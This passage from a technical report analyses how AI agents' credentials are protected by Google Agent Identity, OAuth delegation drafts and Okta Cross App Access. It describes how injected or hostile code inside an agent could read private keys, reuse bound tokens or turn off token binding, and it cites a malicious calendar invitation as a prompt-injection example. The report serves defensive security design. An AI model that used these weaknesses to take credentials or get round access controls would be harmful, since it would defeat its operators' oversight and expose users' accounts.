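Suppose an attacker tricks the agent into printing its token, then copies the token to a laptop and sends the same request from there. The laptop can't present the agent's certificate, so the token doesn't match the connection and the attacker doesn't receive the list, as they would with a bearer token. Google responds with error 401 and the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met", according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*.

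The attacker could also try to copy more from the agent. Only the first result below comes directly from Google's documentation. The others follow from how mTLS works.

| What the attacker has on the laptop | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The token | Google refuses the request |
| The token and a different certificate | Google refuses, because the token belongs to the agent's certificate |
| The token and the agent's certificate | The attacker can't complete the connection without the private key |
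| The token, the agent's certificate and its private key | The binding check passes until the token or certificate expires |

### What protects the private key

The last row matters because the agent's code can read the private key. Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents* gives its location on Cloud Run, a service that runs companies' containers:

```
/var/run/secrets/workload-spiffe-credentials/private_key.pem
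```

Google's sample Python code passes this file to an ordinary web request library. If the agent runs model-written code in the same container with the same file permissions, that code can open the file too.

The container's isolation and the certificate's 24-hour lifetime protect the private key. Some systems keep a private key in a dedicated chip or a separate program that signs data but never releases the key. Google's Cloud Run instructions don't mention such protection, nor do they state whether Google replaces the private key whenever it renews the certificate.

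Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* claims that the binding makes a token usable only in the environment Google set up for the agent. That is true if a thief copies only the token, but a thief who also copies the certificate and key could probably use all three elsewhere for a limited time, unless another rule, such as a limit on network addresses, blocks the request.

Hostile code inside the container can use the agent's key to open its own mTLS connection without copying anything, much as the malicious browser script described by Fett and colleagues could sign proofs without extracting the key. Binding also doesn't stop a malicious instruction like the one in Maria's invitation, because the resulting request comes from the right container with a matching token and certificate.

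As with Microsoft's sidecar, it helps to run model-written code in a separate container, in this case one without access to the key or Google's token service. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Anomalous Access to Metadata Service* describes an alert for when an agent tries to fetch a service account token from the metadata server, an internal address that gives credentials to programs on Google's machines. Google rates this alert as low severity by default, so a busy security team might overlook it.

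### How a token can lose its binding

A developer can turn the protection off with an environment variable, which Google provides for agents that need to share tokens. Google strongly discourages this because it leaves the agents open to credential theft. On Cloud Run, a developer can also turn off the agent's certificate with a command-line option.

A developer might turn off token binding to fix an unrelated problem. In Debian's *_agent_identity_utils.py*, a copy of part of Google's authentication library, if the certificate file is missing, the library tries several times and then stops with an error. This is safer than quietly using an unbound token, but the error message names the variable that turns binding off, and a developer with a broken agent may well set it.

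The library checks this variable inside the agent's process, where hostile code might be able to change it. Google describes setting the variable when a company deploys an agent. Google's servers may still refuse an unbound token from an agent deployed with the protection on. An independent tester could check this by changing the variable from inside a running agent, requesting a token and trying to use it on another computer.

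When one agent on Cloud Run calls another, it sends an identity token to prove who it is. The token is valid only for the agent being called, but by default it is unbound, so anyone who steals it could call that agent until the token expires. Google's Python library requests a bound token when it finds a certificate, but a developer who writes the request by hand must specify a bound token.

### DPoP beyond the gateway

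A company can send its agents' traffic through Agent Gateway, which checks each connection against the company's rules. In this setup, the agent's mTLS connection ends at the gateway. Cloud Storage receives a new connection from the gateway, so it can't check the agent's certificate directly.

Google uses DPoP for this second part of the journey. In the standard version, which Fett and colleagues describe, the client signs a new proof for each request with its own private key. Google divides the work differently:

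1. When the company deploys the agent, Agent Identity creates a key pair for DPoP. It also gives the agent a token that contains an encrypted proof made with the private key.
2. The agent connects to the gateway over mTLS, and Context-Aware Access checks that the agent is using a bound token.
3. The gateway checks whether the company's rules allow the agent to reach Cloud Storage.
4. The gateway has Identity-Aware Proxy, Google's access-checking service, create a second proof, and sends it with the request.
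5. Context-Aware Access checks that the same private key produced both proofs, then lets the request through.

Agent Identity manages the DPoP key, so the agent's code shouldn't need to hold it. But hostile code in the agent can still send requests through the gateway, which will add a valid proof to any request the rules allow.

Google Cloud's own services perform these checks. GitHub, for example, doesn't run Context-Aware Access, so the proofs don't bind a GitHub token.

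### The auth manager

The Agent Identity auth manager is Google's vault for credentials to other services. It stores API keys, OAuth client secrets and the tokens that users have authorized. For each service, an administrator creates an auth provider that holds the credential or OAuth settings. The administrator uses IAM, Google's permission system, to decide which agents may use the provider.

The Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's library for building agents, can fetch these credentials automatically. If Maria's company used it with her calendar, a booking would work like this:

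1. Maria approves access on the calendar service's consent page, and the auth manager stores the resulting tokens.
2. The model asks for the booking tool and supplies a time, a title and a guest.
3. ADK intercepts the tool call and asks the auth manager for Maria's token. The agent proves its identity with its own Google credential.
4. The auth manager returns Maria's token to the agent.
5. ADK adds the token to the request and sends it to the calendar.

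Google Cloud's *Agent Identity auth manager overview* describes ADK as injecting credentials into requests. ADK runs as part of the agent's code, not as a separate program, so the credential enters the agent's process in step 4.

When the tool is on an MCP server, ADK can add the credential without passing it to any function the developer wrote. With another kind of tool, ADK gives the credential to the developer's function, as AWS's SDK does.

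A weather example in Google Cloud's *Authenticate using API key with auth manager* shows how such a function could leak a key to the model. The function takes the API key from the vault and puts it in the URL of its request. If the request succeeds, the function returns only the weather, but if it fails, the function gives the model the weather service's whole error message. A service that repeats the URL in its error messages would put the key into the model's context. Google's weather service may never do this, but a developer could copy the pattern for a service that does.

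The agent's certificate also does not protect the token that the vault returns. In Google Cloud's *Authenticate using 3-legged OAuth with auth manager*, the sample code sends a user's token to Spotify as a bearer token.

| Credential | Where the agent uses it | What happens on another computer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's access token | Google Cloud services | Google refuses it by default |
| User's token from the auth manager | An outside service | It works if the service accepts bearer tokens |
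| API key from the auth manager | An outside service | It works unless the service restricts where people can use it |

The binding does help protect the vault. A thief who copied only the agent's Google token shouldn't be able to use it from a laptop to get Maria's calendar token from the auth manager. Hostile code inside the agent can still request that token, as with AWS's vault.

Google describes a safer arrangement for companies that combine Agent Identity with both Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for employees. The auth manager encrypts the user's credential, and only the gateway decrypts it, so the agent never has a usable version. Google makes this claim for users' credentials, such as those from Gemini Enterprise's ready-made connections, but not for API keys or for every custom agent that uses the gateway.

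The developer may be able to retrieve credentials too. Google's setup instructions show how to give a developer's personal account the same access to an auth provider as the deployed agent, for testing on their own computer. If the credential is an API key, the developer could then fetch the real key. The company should remove this access after testing or use a separate test key.

The agent's code can request specific OAuth scopes, but the service behind the auth provider may limit the choice. With GitHub and Microsoft, the auth manager supports only one scope per integration. With ServiceNow, a system for managing office and IT requests, an administrator sets the scopes, and the agent can't get others by requesting them.

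### Permissions at Google Cloud

IAM uses an agent's identity to determine what it may do. A new agent on Agent Runtime, Google's hosting service for agents, can use its own logs, memories and sandboxes and call a model. An administrator must grant any other access, such as to the company's files.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used credentials stolen from an agent to read all the Cloud Storage data in a customer's project. TechRadar attributed this to excessive default permissions. The researchers tested Google's older default account, not Agent Identity, so the result doesn't show whether the newer service works as designed.

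Three types of policy control an agent's access to Google Cloud:

| Policy | What it does | Example for the scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow policy | Grants permissions on chosen resources | Read the list of meeting rooms |
| Deny policy | Blocks permissions even if an allow policy grants them | Never delete a storage bucket, the top-level container for files |
| Principal Access Boundary | Limits the resources an agent can reach, whatever its other permissions | Use only resources in the office-services folder |

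All three have to permit a request. If an administrator accidentally gave every agent in the company permission to read and delete files, the boundary would still keep the scheduling agent out of the payroll department's folder. It wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the list of rooms, which is inside the boundary, but a deny policy on deleting files would.

Google recommends giving common permissions, such as writing logs, to all agents in a project and granting access to sensitive data one agent at a time. The project-wide grant also covers agents that the company adds later, so it should contain only permissions that any agent could safely have.

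Companies should check Google's sample policies before using them. A comment in the sample deny policy describes it as blocking agents from creating or deleting buckets, but the policy actually denies permissions for deleting buckets and creating IAM roles, so an agent could still create a bucket. The agents' address in the policy is also in a different format from the one used on the rest of the page, so the policy might not match any agents. The sample for Principal Access Boundary applies to every identity in the organization, and a company that copied it unchanged could lock its employees out of their own files.

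Like AWS's IAM rules, these policies can keep Maria's agent from using the calendar's auth provider but can't narrow her calendar token's scope. With Agent Gateway, an administrator can also allow or block MCP tools by name, or allow only those that read data, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*. By default, the gateway blocks tools the company hasn't registered. Like AWS's policy engine, it also has a mode that only logs what it would have blocked.

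### Release status in late 2026

Google Cloud's *IAM release notes* (2026) give the dates for Agent Identity and the auth manager. Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* announced the status of the agent policies at Google's April conference. Mitchell's *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (2026) reported the general release of Agent Gateway on July 30. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) cover the gateway's newer versions.

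| Part | Latest dated status |
|---|---|
| Agent Identity on Agent Runtime | Generally available since April 22, 2026 |
| Bound tokens | On by default; Google listed Context-Aware Access for agents as a preview in April 2026 |
| Agent Identity on Cloud Run | Setup commands still in beta in October 2026 |
| Auth manager | Generally available since August 22, 2026 |
| IAM allow and deny policies for agents | Generally available since April 2026 |
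| Principal Access Boundary for agents | Preview in April 2026; no general release announced by late August |
| Agent Gateway | Generally available by July 30, 2026 |
| Agent Gateway for Google Kubernetes Engine, Google's service for running groups of containers | Preview since November 12, 2026 |
| Agent Gateway for agents on other clouds | Limited preview since November 11, 2026 |

Google Cloud's *为 Cloud Run 配置 Agent Platform 功能* ("Configure Agent Platform features for Cloud Run") says that Google enables the certificate by default for agents deployed on Cloud Run with an agent identity. But Google's overview of Agent Gateway lists only Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise as supported hosts. An agent on Cloud Run can therefore have bound tokens for Google's services while its own process holds its users' tokens for everything else.

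## OAuth proposals that name the agent in the token

When Maria approves an ordinary OAuth request, the resulting token usually identifies her and the application that asked. Suppose her company's chat application runs scheduling, travel and expenses agents, and also lets her edit her calendar by hand. If all of these share one OAuth client, every token sent to the calendar identifies Maria and the chat application, so it doesn't show which agent moved a meeting or whether Maria moved it herself.

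Since 2025, engineers have proposed several ways to put the agent's name in the token. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the IETF that expire after six months unless someone posts a new version. An individual draft represents only its authors' views. An IETF working group can adopt a draft and develop it further, but an adopted draft isn't yet a standard, and none of the drafts described here has become one.

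### The on-behalf-of draft of 2025

Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed two new parameters for the authorization code grant, the route by which a user consents. In Maria's case, their design would work like this:

1. The chat application tries to reach the calendar for the scheduling agent. The calendar refuses and asks for Maria's approval.
2. The application sends Maria's browser to the authorization server. The request includes "requested_actor", which names the scheduling agent.
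3. The authorization server asks Maria for consent, and its consent screen can now name the agent as well as the application.
4. The application exchanges the resulting code for an access token. It adds "actor_token", a credential that proves the agent's identity.
5. The authorization server issues a token that records Maria, the agent and the application between them.

With made-up values, the new parameters fit into the two requests roughly as follows:

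```
Maria's browser to the authorization server
  client_id       = chat-app
  scope           = events.read events.write
  requested_actor = scheduling-agent

Chat application to the authorization server
  code        = SINGLE_USE_CODE
  actor_token = TOKEN_THAT_PROVES_SCHEDULING_AGENT
```

The design needs both parameters because "requested_actor" is only a name that the application supplies. Without the second check, the travel agent could get a token by asking for consent in the scheduling agent's name.

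OAuth token exchange already accepts a token that identifies the actor, but normally the user sees no consent screen. Dissanayaka and Senarath propose showing the user the agent's name while they can still refuse.

The design does not move any credential away from the agent. The application still receives the access token, and someone must now store the actor token too. If the access token is a bearer token, a thief can use it as easily as before, and the calendar's log will attribute the thief's requests to the scheduling agent.

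The first version of the draft appeared on May 2, 2025 and the last on August 25. The draft expired on February 26, 2026, and no working group had adopted it.

### Drafts that reuse existing standards

Kasselman and colleagues treat the agent itself as the OAuth client and name it in the token's "client_id" claim, so their proposal needs no new parameters. This solves the problem only if the company registers each agent separately instead of registering the chat application once for all of them.

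Their draft is mainly a guide to which standard to use for which job. For example, a calendar service may consist of several smaller programs, such as one that books rooms and another that sends invitations. If Maria's access token is passed between them, someone who finds it in a log could use it to book other meetings. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which covers one particular request and fails if anyone changes the details. When an agent needs a service with a different authorization server, they recommend a two-step exchange. The ID-JAG draft behind Okta's Cross App Access is one version of this exchange.

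They also specify what counts as Maria's approval. If she clicks a "Book it?" button that the agent shows in the chat, the agent must still get her approval confirmed by the authorization server, which could send a notification to her phone. This is sensible because hostile code in the agent could fake the click. However, the authors concede that the existing protocol for such notifications fits poorly when the need for approval arises halfway through a task.

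The draft leaves out how to turn Maria's request into scopes. Someone or something has to decide that "book an hour with Tom" requires access to calendar events but not email. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for access, but they don't specify that step.

The six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted their draft, and by September 9, 2026 a working group draft had replaced the individual draft by Kasselman and colleagues.

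*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) also defines no new claims, but it requires many features that OAuth leaves optional. Each request must name exactly one target service. Every access token must be bound to a key that the agent has proved it holds. The consent screen must show the agent, the developer responsible for it, the target service, the consequences of each scope and how long the access will last.

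Kumar also separates the developer's identity from the user's. A developer's API key can't substitute for Maria's consent. An automated policy may refuse or narrow a request, but it can't approve one for her. Otherwise the party requesting access could approve it.

Kumar works for Orchestrum Technologies and is the draft's only author. It is still an individual draft and expires on March 3, 2027. The draft's reference software, Grantex, doesn't yet follow it fully. Grantex puts a key's fingerprint in its tokens, but the services that receive them don't check that the sender holds the key. Until they do, a thief could presumably use a stolen token like any bearer token.

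### A chain of three exchanges

An agent may pass part of a task to another agent, which may pass part of that to a third. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, a 2026 proposal by Liu, Zhu and colleagues from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, argues that the "act" claim doesn't record enough about such a chain. The claim can list the agents, but it doesn't show what access each one passed on, and the authorization server writes it without confirmation from the agents. It also gives the server no way to stop and ask the user. The proposal would add a second claim, "delegation_chain", with one record for each time an agent passes access to another.

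Suppose Maria asks a general assistant to arrange a client meeting. The assistant hands the job to a meeting agent, which hands the booking to the scheduling agent. The scheduling agent then asks an availability agent to look for a free hour. One office service holds the company's contacts, rooms and calendars.

| Step | Who gets a token | Scope of that token |
|---|---|---|
| Maria consents | Assistant | contacts.read, rooms.book, events.write, events.read |
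| First exchange | Meeting agent | rooms.book, events.write, events.read |
| Second exchange | Scheduling agent | events.write, events.read |
| Third exchange | Availability agent | events.read |

In each exchange, the agent that is delegating presents its own token, names the receiving agent and requests a scope. The authorization server checks that the token is valid and allows delegation, that the receiving agent is genuine, and that the requested scope lies within the delegating agent's own. If *S*₀ is the scope Maria granted and *S*₁ to *S*₃ are the scopes after each exchange, the rule is:

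*S*₃ ⊆ *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀

The scheduling agent therefore can't give the availability agent permission to book rooms. Maria granted the assistant that permission, but the scheduling agent never received it.

The server may also pause an exchange until Maria approves it. Liu and colleagues recommend this when an agent first receives delegated access, when the operation is risky, and when the access crosses into another organisation.

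The availability agent's token might contain the following claims. This made-up example leaves out the expiry time and the earlier agents in "act".

```json
{
  "aud": "https://office.example.com",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "scope": "events.read",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/availability" },
  "delegation_chain": [
    {
      "delegator_id": "spiffe://example.com/scheduling",
      "delegatee_id": "spiffe://example.com/availability",
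      "delegation_timestamp": 1791367320,
      "scope": "events.read",
      "as_signature": "SIGNATURE_3"
    },
    {
      "delegator_id": "spiffe://example.com/meeting",
      "delegatee_id": "spiffe://example.com/scheduling",
      "delegation_timestamp": 1791367260,
      "scope": "events.write events.read",
      "as_signature": "SIGNATURE_2"
    },
    {
      "delegator_id": "spiffe://example.com/assistant",
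      "delegatee_id": "spiffe://example.com/meeting",
      "delegation_timestamp": 1791367200,
      "scope": "rooms.book events.write events.read",
      "as_signature": "SIGNATURE_1"
    }
  ]
}
```

The office service is last in the chain and receives only this token. It can check some things itself but has to trust the authorization server for others.

| Question | Can the office service check it from the token? |
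|---|---|
| Did the authorization server approve each exchange? | Yes, from its signature on each record |
| Do the records join up? | Yes, because each receiving agent is the next one to delegate, and the last matches "act" |
| Did the scope stay the same or narrow each time? | Only if the records include the scope, which is optional |
| Did each agent agree to pass on its access? | Only if the agent also signed the record, which the authors recommend but don't require |
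| Did Maria grant the access that the assistant passed on? | No, because the first record starts with the assistant; the service can ask the authorization server |
| Is this what Maria wanted? | No |

The smallest version that Liu and colleagues allow leaves scopes out of the records, so the office service sees only the final scope. They criticise "act" for the same weakness. This may not matter inside one company, where the service already trusts the authorization server to enforce the rule, but it matters more when the chain crosses several companies.

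A record can also contain a detailed policy, such as one that permits a stock check for a single item. Such policies can be narrower than any scope, but a server may find it practically impossible to tell whether one complicated policy is stricter than another. The proposal lets a server in a second organisation rely on the first server's signature instead of comparing the policies itself.

Having agents sign delegations themselves would make it harder for a compromised authorization server to forge one. But each agent needs a private key to sign, and hostile code in its runtime could use that key to sign a delegation the agent's developer never intended.

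*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li et al., 2026), a proposal from Huawei, relies on such keys even more. An agent signs a narrower token for the next agent without contacting the authorization server, and the final service checks the whole chain. This saves a request at each step, but the authorization server can't refuse a particular delegation or ask Maria about it first.

| Draft | What it adds | Status in early October 2026 |
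|---|---|---|
| Dissanayaka and Senarath | Names and authenticates the agent when the user consents | Expired without adoption |
| Kasselman and colleagues | A guide to existing standards, with the agent as the client | Adopted by the WIMSE working group |
| Kumar | Stricter rules for consent, bound tokens and delegation | Individual draft; expires March 3, 2027 |
| Liu and colleagues | A signed record of each delegation | Individual draft; expires December 8, 2026 |
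| Li and colleagues | Delegation without contacting the authorization server | Individual draft; expires January 25, 2027 |

### "Delegation Without Trust"

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, and ask whether the agent can then exceed the authority delegated to it. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a security product for agents.

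The authors list eight requirements for a safe system. Access must be traceable to a person and can only narrow as agents pass it on. Tokens must be bound and short-lived, keys must change automatically, and administrators need revocation and reliable logs. The most important requirement, in their view, is that a program outside the model must decide whether each call may go ahead.

They assessed four systems against this list. They ran LangGraph, a library for building agents, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of two similar libraries, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization specification for MCP. By default, the three libraries met none of the requirements, though the authors acknowledge that none of the three is presented as an authorization system. MCP met one requirement fully, short-lived tokens, and five in part.

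These ratings are only approximate. The authors rated MCP again in another table, which compares nine standards against the same eight requirements, and its ratings there differ on three of the eight. For example, MCP partly supports revocation in one table but doesn't support it at all in the other. Their finding that no single standard meets all eight requirements is more reliable, because several of the standards do only one job. DPoP, for instance, only binds tokens to keys.

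#### The broker

Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines of Python that sits between the agents and their tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that has narrower permissions and is bound to the receiving agent's identity. On each tool call, the broker checks that the token has a valid signature, hasn't been revoked, is presented by the right agent and permits the call. Revoking a token also disables the tokens derived from it, which ordinary token exchange doesn't guarantee.

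The paper tests its design and a "default runtime", built for comparison, against the same four threats. The default runtime gives the first agent one powerful bearer token and passes it unchanged to every other agent and tool, and the model decides which actions to allow.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Default runtime | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Tricks an agent into misusing its own authority | Succeeds | Blocked |
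| Token theft | Copies a token and uses it elsewhere | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Privilege escalation | Makes an agent use permissions its task doesn't need | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Compromised sub-agent | Takes over an agent that received too much access | Succeeds | Blocked |

The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a token's restrictions or using an expired token. As the authors had expected, a further attack succeeded, in which an attacker who could present the victim's identity used the victim's stolen token. Google's bound tokens have the same limit when hostile code can read the agent's private key.

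#### What the authors' own test shows

The default runtime could hardly have passed, because the attacker controls the model and the model's output determines what the runtime allows. This runtime may resemble many agents that developers build without an identity service, but not an agent behind AgentCore Gateway, where a program outside the model can already refuse calls. Comparing the broker with such a gateway would have shown more clearly what the broker adds.

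The confused deputy result also depends on the paper's example. The paper defines this threat as the unintended use of real authority, but the broker can't detect intent. If Maria's agent may edit her events, the malicious invitation in her calendar would get past every check. Any action the broker blocked must have been outside the agent's narrowed permissions.

In another test, the authors sent the broker 200,000 random or altered tokens, and it accepted none. This test could reveal a programming mistake, such as a code path that skips the signature check, but it reveals almost nothing about the strength of the signature. If the signature is 256 bits long, the expected number of successful random guesses in 200,000 attempts is 200,000 × 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷².

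In 2,000 simulated delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the shared bearer token but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The authors note that the size of this gap depends on how large they made the environment and the tasks. They emphasize that the broker's limit stays the same as the environment grows, which is a real advantage. But the simulation gave each sub-agent exactly the permissions its task needed. In a real company, someone has to work out those permissions from a request in ordinary language, a step that Kasselman and colleagues leave open.

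The broker took about 2.6 microseconds to perform a check on a laptop. Running the broker on another machine would add network time, but the delay would probably still be short compared with the time a model takes to answer.

The experiments show that a small program can apply these rules consistently and with little overhead, but not how often real attacks would fail. The same two people designed the broker and the attacks, used no live model, and haven't connected the broker to any of the libraries they assessed. They also haven't released the code, so nobody else can repeat the test. Their finding about LangGraph has better support because they cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached the same conclusion.

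### Whether agents need new OAuth parameters

Kasselman and colleagues argue that people working in isolation keep reinventing existing mechanisms, which leads to incompatible systems. According to the minutes of the IETF's June *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman told the working group that AI is software and that its engineers aren't starting from scratch. Kumar's draft offers some support for this view. Kumar replaced the previous version's own short names for several token claims with the standard ones.

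Existing products and failures support the same conclusion. Microsoft Entra already issues tokens that name Maria as the subject and the agent as the actor, without the parameters from the 2025 draft. And many services don't use ordinary OAuth correctly. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, who found that more than 40 percent offered tools without any authentication. A new token parameter wouldn't help those servers, because they don't require a token at all. Zhou's team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

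Supporters of new parameters can reply that a list of standards isn't a working design. At the June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the draft by Kasselman and colleagues but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards". Another participant wanted it to cover chains of agents clearly, and one from the MCP project asked for specific examples of delegation. Registering every agent as its own client could also burden a company that creates agents automatically, perhaps for a single task. The 2025 draft would have let one registered application name a different agent in each request.

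*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues more broadly that existing mechanisms were designed for one organisation and a small number of delegations. An agent that calls agents at other companies may exceed both limits.

The two camps overlap. Aaron Parecki of Okta is an author of both the draft that reuses existing standards and the one that adds "delegation_chain", which still relies on token exchange. For a single agent that acts for Maria, existing OAuth seems sufficient, as long as the agent has its own registration. The case for a new token claim is stronger when a delegation chain crosses companies, because the last service in the chain may have no reason to trust that another company's authorization server narrowed the scope at each step, and the "act" claim doesn't let it check.

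## Okta Cross App Access

Okta is an identity provider that many companies use for single sign-on (SSO), which lets employees sign in once and then open many applications. Its Cross App Access (XAA) protocol lets a company decide which agents may access which applications. Without it, employees make that decision themselves, on a separate consent screen for each application.

Okta's (2025) announcement of Cross App Access (XAA) gives an example of how access works without it. An employee signs in to an AI tool with her company account, then connects it to the company's chat application, file store and project tracker, approving each connection separately. The identity provider takes no part in these approvals, so the IT department can't see which tools can read which data. With XAA, the tool requests access from Okta, which applies rules that an administrator has set.

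Cross App Access changes who approves access, but the agent's request to the calendar still needs an access token. Whether the agent's code can read that token depends on which program carries out the exchange.

### The exchange step by step

Cross App Access (XAA) relies on a signed message called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. The identity provider uses the grant to tell one application's authorization server that a particular client may act for a particular user. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft that the IETF's OAuth working group has adopted, defines it.

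Suppose Maria's scheduling agent runs in one vendor's application and her company's calendar comes from another vendor. The application and the calendar both use the company's identity provider for sign-in.

1. Maria signs in to the agent's application. The identity provider gives the application an ID token, a signed statement of who she is, and perhaps a refresh token.
2. The application sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for a grant for the calendar. It lists the scopes it wants and proves its own identity with its client credential.
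3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token for this application. It then applies the administrator's policy, which may remove some of the scopes or refuse the request.
4. The identity provider returns the ID-JAG.
5. The application presents the ID-JAG to the calendar's authorization server and proves its identity again, this time as a client of the calendar.
6. The calendar's authorization server checks the grant, applies its own policy and issues an access token.
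7. The application uses the access token to book the meeting.

Maria takes part only in step 1. The grant for her booking might contain these fields, with made-up values:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "U019488227",
  "aud": "https://auth.calendar.example",
  "client_id": "scheduling-agent",
  "resource": "https://api.calendar.example",
  "scope": "events.read events.write",
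  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "jti": "9e43f81b64a3"
}
```

The "aud" claim identifies the calendar's authorization server, because only that server should accept the grant. In an access token, the audience would be the calendar, which is identified here by the "resource" claim. The "iat" claim gives the time of issue, here five minutes before the grant expires, and "jti" is a unique number for this grant.

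The "client_id" claim ties the ID-JAG to one client of the calendar. If another program presents the ID-JAG, the authorization server must refuse it. A thief who copies only the ID-JAG therefore can't exchange it for an access token.

A grant also works at only one authorization server. If the agent needs the company's chat application as well, it must request a second grant from the identity provider, which gives the company another chance to refuse access.

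The access token can last much longer than the grant. In the draft's example, the ID-JAG lasts 300 seconds, while the access token that the chat application then issues lasts 86,400 seconds, or one day. Parecki and colleagues advise applications not to issue refresh tokens in this exchange, so the agent needs a valid grant to get a new access token when the old one expires. But if the token lasts a day, the identity provider may have no control over what the agent does until the next day.

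A grant can include an "act" claim, but the draft doesn't define how the identity provider should check the agent's identity before adding it. In Okta's product, administrators can avoid having several agents share one client by registering each agent as its own entry in Okta's directory.

### What stays with the agent

The application that carries out the exchange handles several credentials:

| Credential | What it allows |
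|---|---|
| Client credential for the identity provider | Requests for grants, together with a user's ID token or refresh token |
| Client credential for the calendar | Exchange of a grant for an access token |
| Maria's ID token | Requests for grants in her name, together with the client credential |
| Refresh token from the identity provider, if there is one | New ID tokens, and at some identity providers new grants directly |
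| ID-JAG | An access token for the calendar, together with the client credential |
| Access token | Requests to Maria's calendar, within the token's scope |

If the application is the agent's code, all of these are in the agent's runtime. The two client credentials may be the same private key or two different secrets.

XAA can improve on ordinary OAuth by reducing the number of refresh tokens an agent holds. An agent that reaches ten applications through consent screens may have ten refresh tokens for Maria, while with XAA it needs at most one, from the identity provider. But that token can be more powerful, because a thief who has it and the client credential may be able to get grants for every application company policy allows the agent to reach, without waiting for Maria to sign in again.

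Parecki and colleagues therefore recommend the exchange only for clients that can keep a credential secret, and an ordinary user consent screen for other clients. Cursor and VS Code, two programming tools that support XAA, run on employees' computers, where a shared client secret is hard to protect. They may handle the exchange on a server or give each installation its own key, and a company should find out which before approving them.

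The draft also lets the application bind the grant to a private key with DPoP. An identity provider could ignore the application's proof and return an unbound grant without warning, so the draft tells the application to check the grant for the key's fingerprint. The access tokens in the draft's examples are ordinary bearer tokens.

### Okta's guide for AgentCore agents

Okta's *Secure an Imported Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Agent* shows where the credentials end up in practice. It tells developers to carry out both exchanges inside the agent's own Python code. The main steps look roughly like this, with simplified function names:

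```python
private_key = os.environ["AGENT_PRIVATE_KEY_JWK"]

def handle(message):
    id_token = message["id_token"]
    grant = get_grant(id_token, private_key)
    access_token = get_access_token(grant, private_key)
    return call_second_agent(message["prompt"], access_token)
```

An Okta administrator has to approve the agent, its connection and its scope before this code will work. The code still receives the user's ID token, the grant and the access token, and it reads the agent's private key from an environment variable. Okta advises keeping the key in a secrets manager, but the code has the key in readable form once it starts. Model-written code in the same runtime could probably read the key too.

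The private key is the worst of these to lose, because the guide gives it no expiry date and the code uses it to sign a new proof of identity for each exchange. Okta doesn't keep a copy, so the administrator has to send the key to the developer safely.

The code then attaches the access token to a request to a second agent on Amazon's Bedrock service, where a small program can read the token and forward it to a protected system. Okta also recommends that production agents keep the grant and the access token in memory until they expire, which saves two requests each time but leaves both in the runtime for longer.

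The guide's complete program uses a component called RSAAlgorithm without importing it, so the program would fail when it first tried to sign a proof. A developer can easily fix this, but the mistake suggests that nobody tested the published version.

The guide also appears to depart from the draft. Parecki and colleagues say an identity provider must not issue an access token in exchange for its own grant within the same trust domain, because this could accidentally widen the agent's access. In the guide, both authorization servers belong to the same Okta customer and share a web domain. Okta may regard them as separate trust domains because each has its own issuer address and policies.

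Okta's developer documentation describes the exchange code as identical for any agent, so an agent hosted elsewhere would hold the same credentials if its developer followed the same pattern.

A developer can move the exchange out of the agent's code. Zuplo's *Cross App Access (XAA)* describes a gateway that requests the grant and exchanges it for the access token. The agent connects to the gateway with ordinary OAuth and should hold only its token for the gateway. Zuplo sells this gateway, and its description isn't a test of the product.

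AWS published two other designs in November 2026, according to machine-written French summaries of its guide. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) summarises the first, in which a separate backend gets the grant from Okta and AgentCore Identity exchanges it for an access token. According to the summary, the agent's code doesn't see the credentials, which presumably means the client credentials, since AgentCore Identity normally hands the access token to the agent's code. The exchange added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took about 30 seconds.

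In the second design, described in Le Fil IA's *Gouvernez l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), AgentCore Gateway itself handles the grant exchange for each system it connects to. If this works like the gateway's other outgoing options, the final access token should also stay out of the agent's runtime.

An Okta administrator could approve the same agent with the same scopes in all of these designs, so the approval alone doesn't show whether hostile code in the agent could steal a token.

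### Three separate decisions

When Maria's agent tries to book a meeting, three decisions limit what it can do.

| Decision | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| May this agent act for this user at this application, and with which scopes? | The company, through its identity provider | Maria's department may use the scheduling agent with the calendar, to read and write events |
| Which scopes does the access token get? | The application's authorization server | The calendar lets outside agents read events but not change them |
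| What may this user do? | The application, from the user's own permissions | Maria may open her team's calendars but not the board's |

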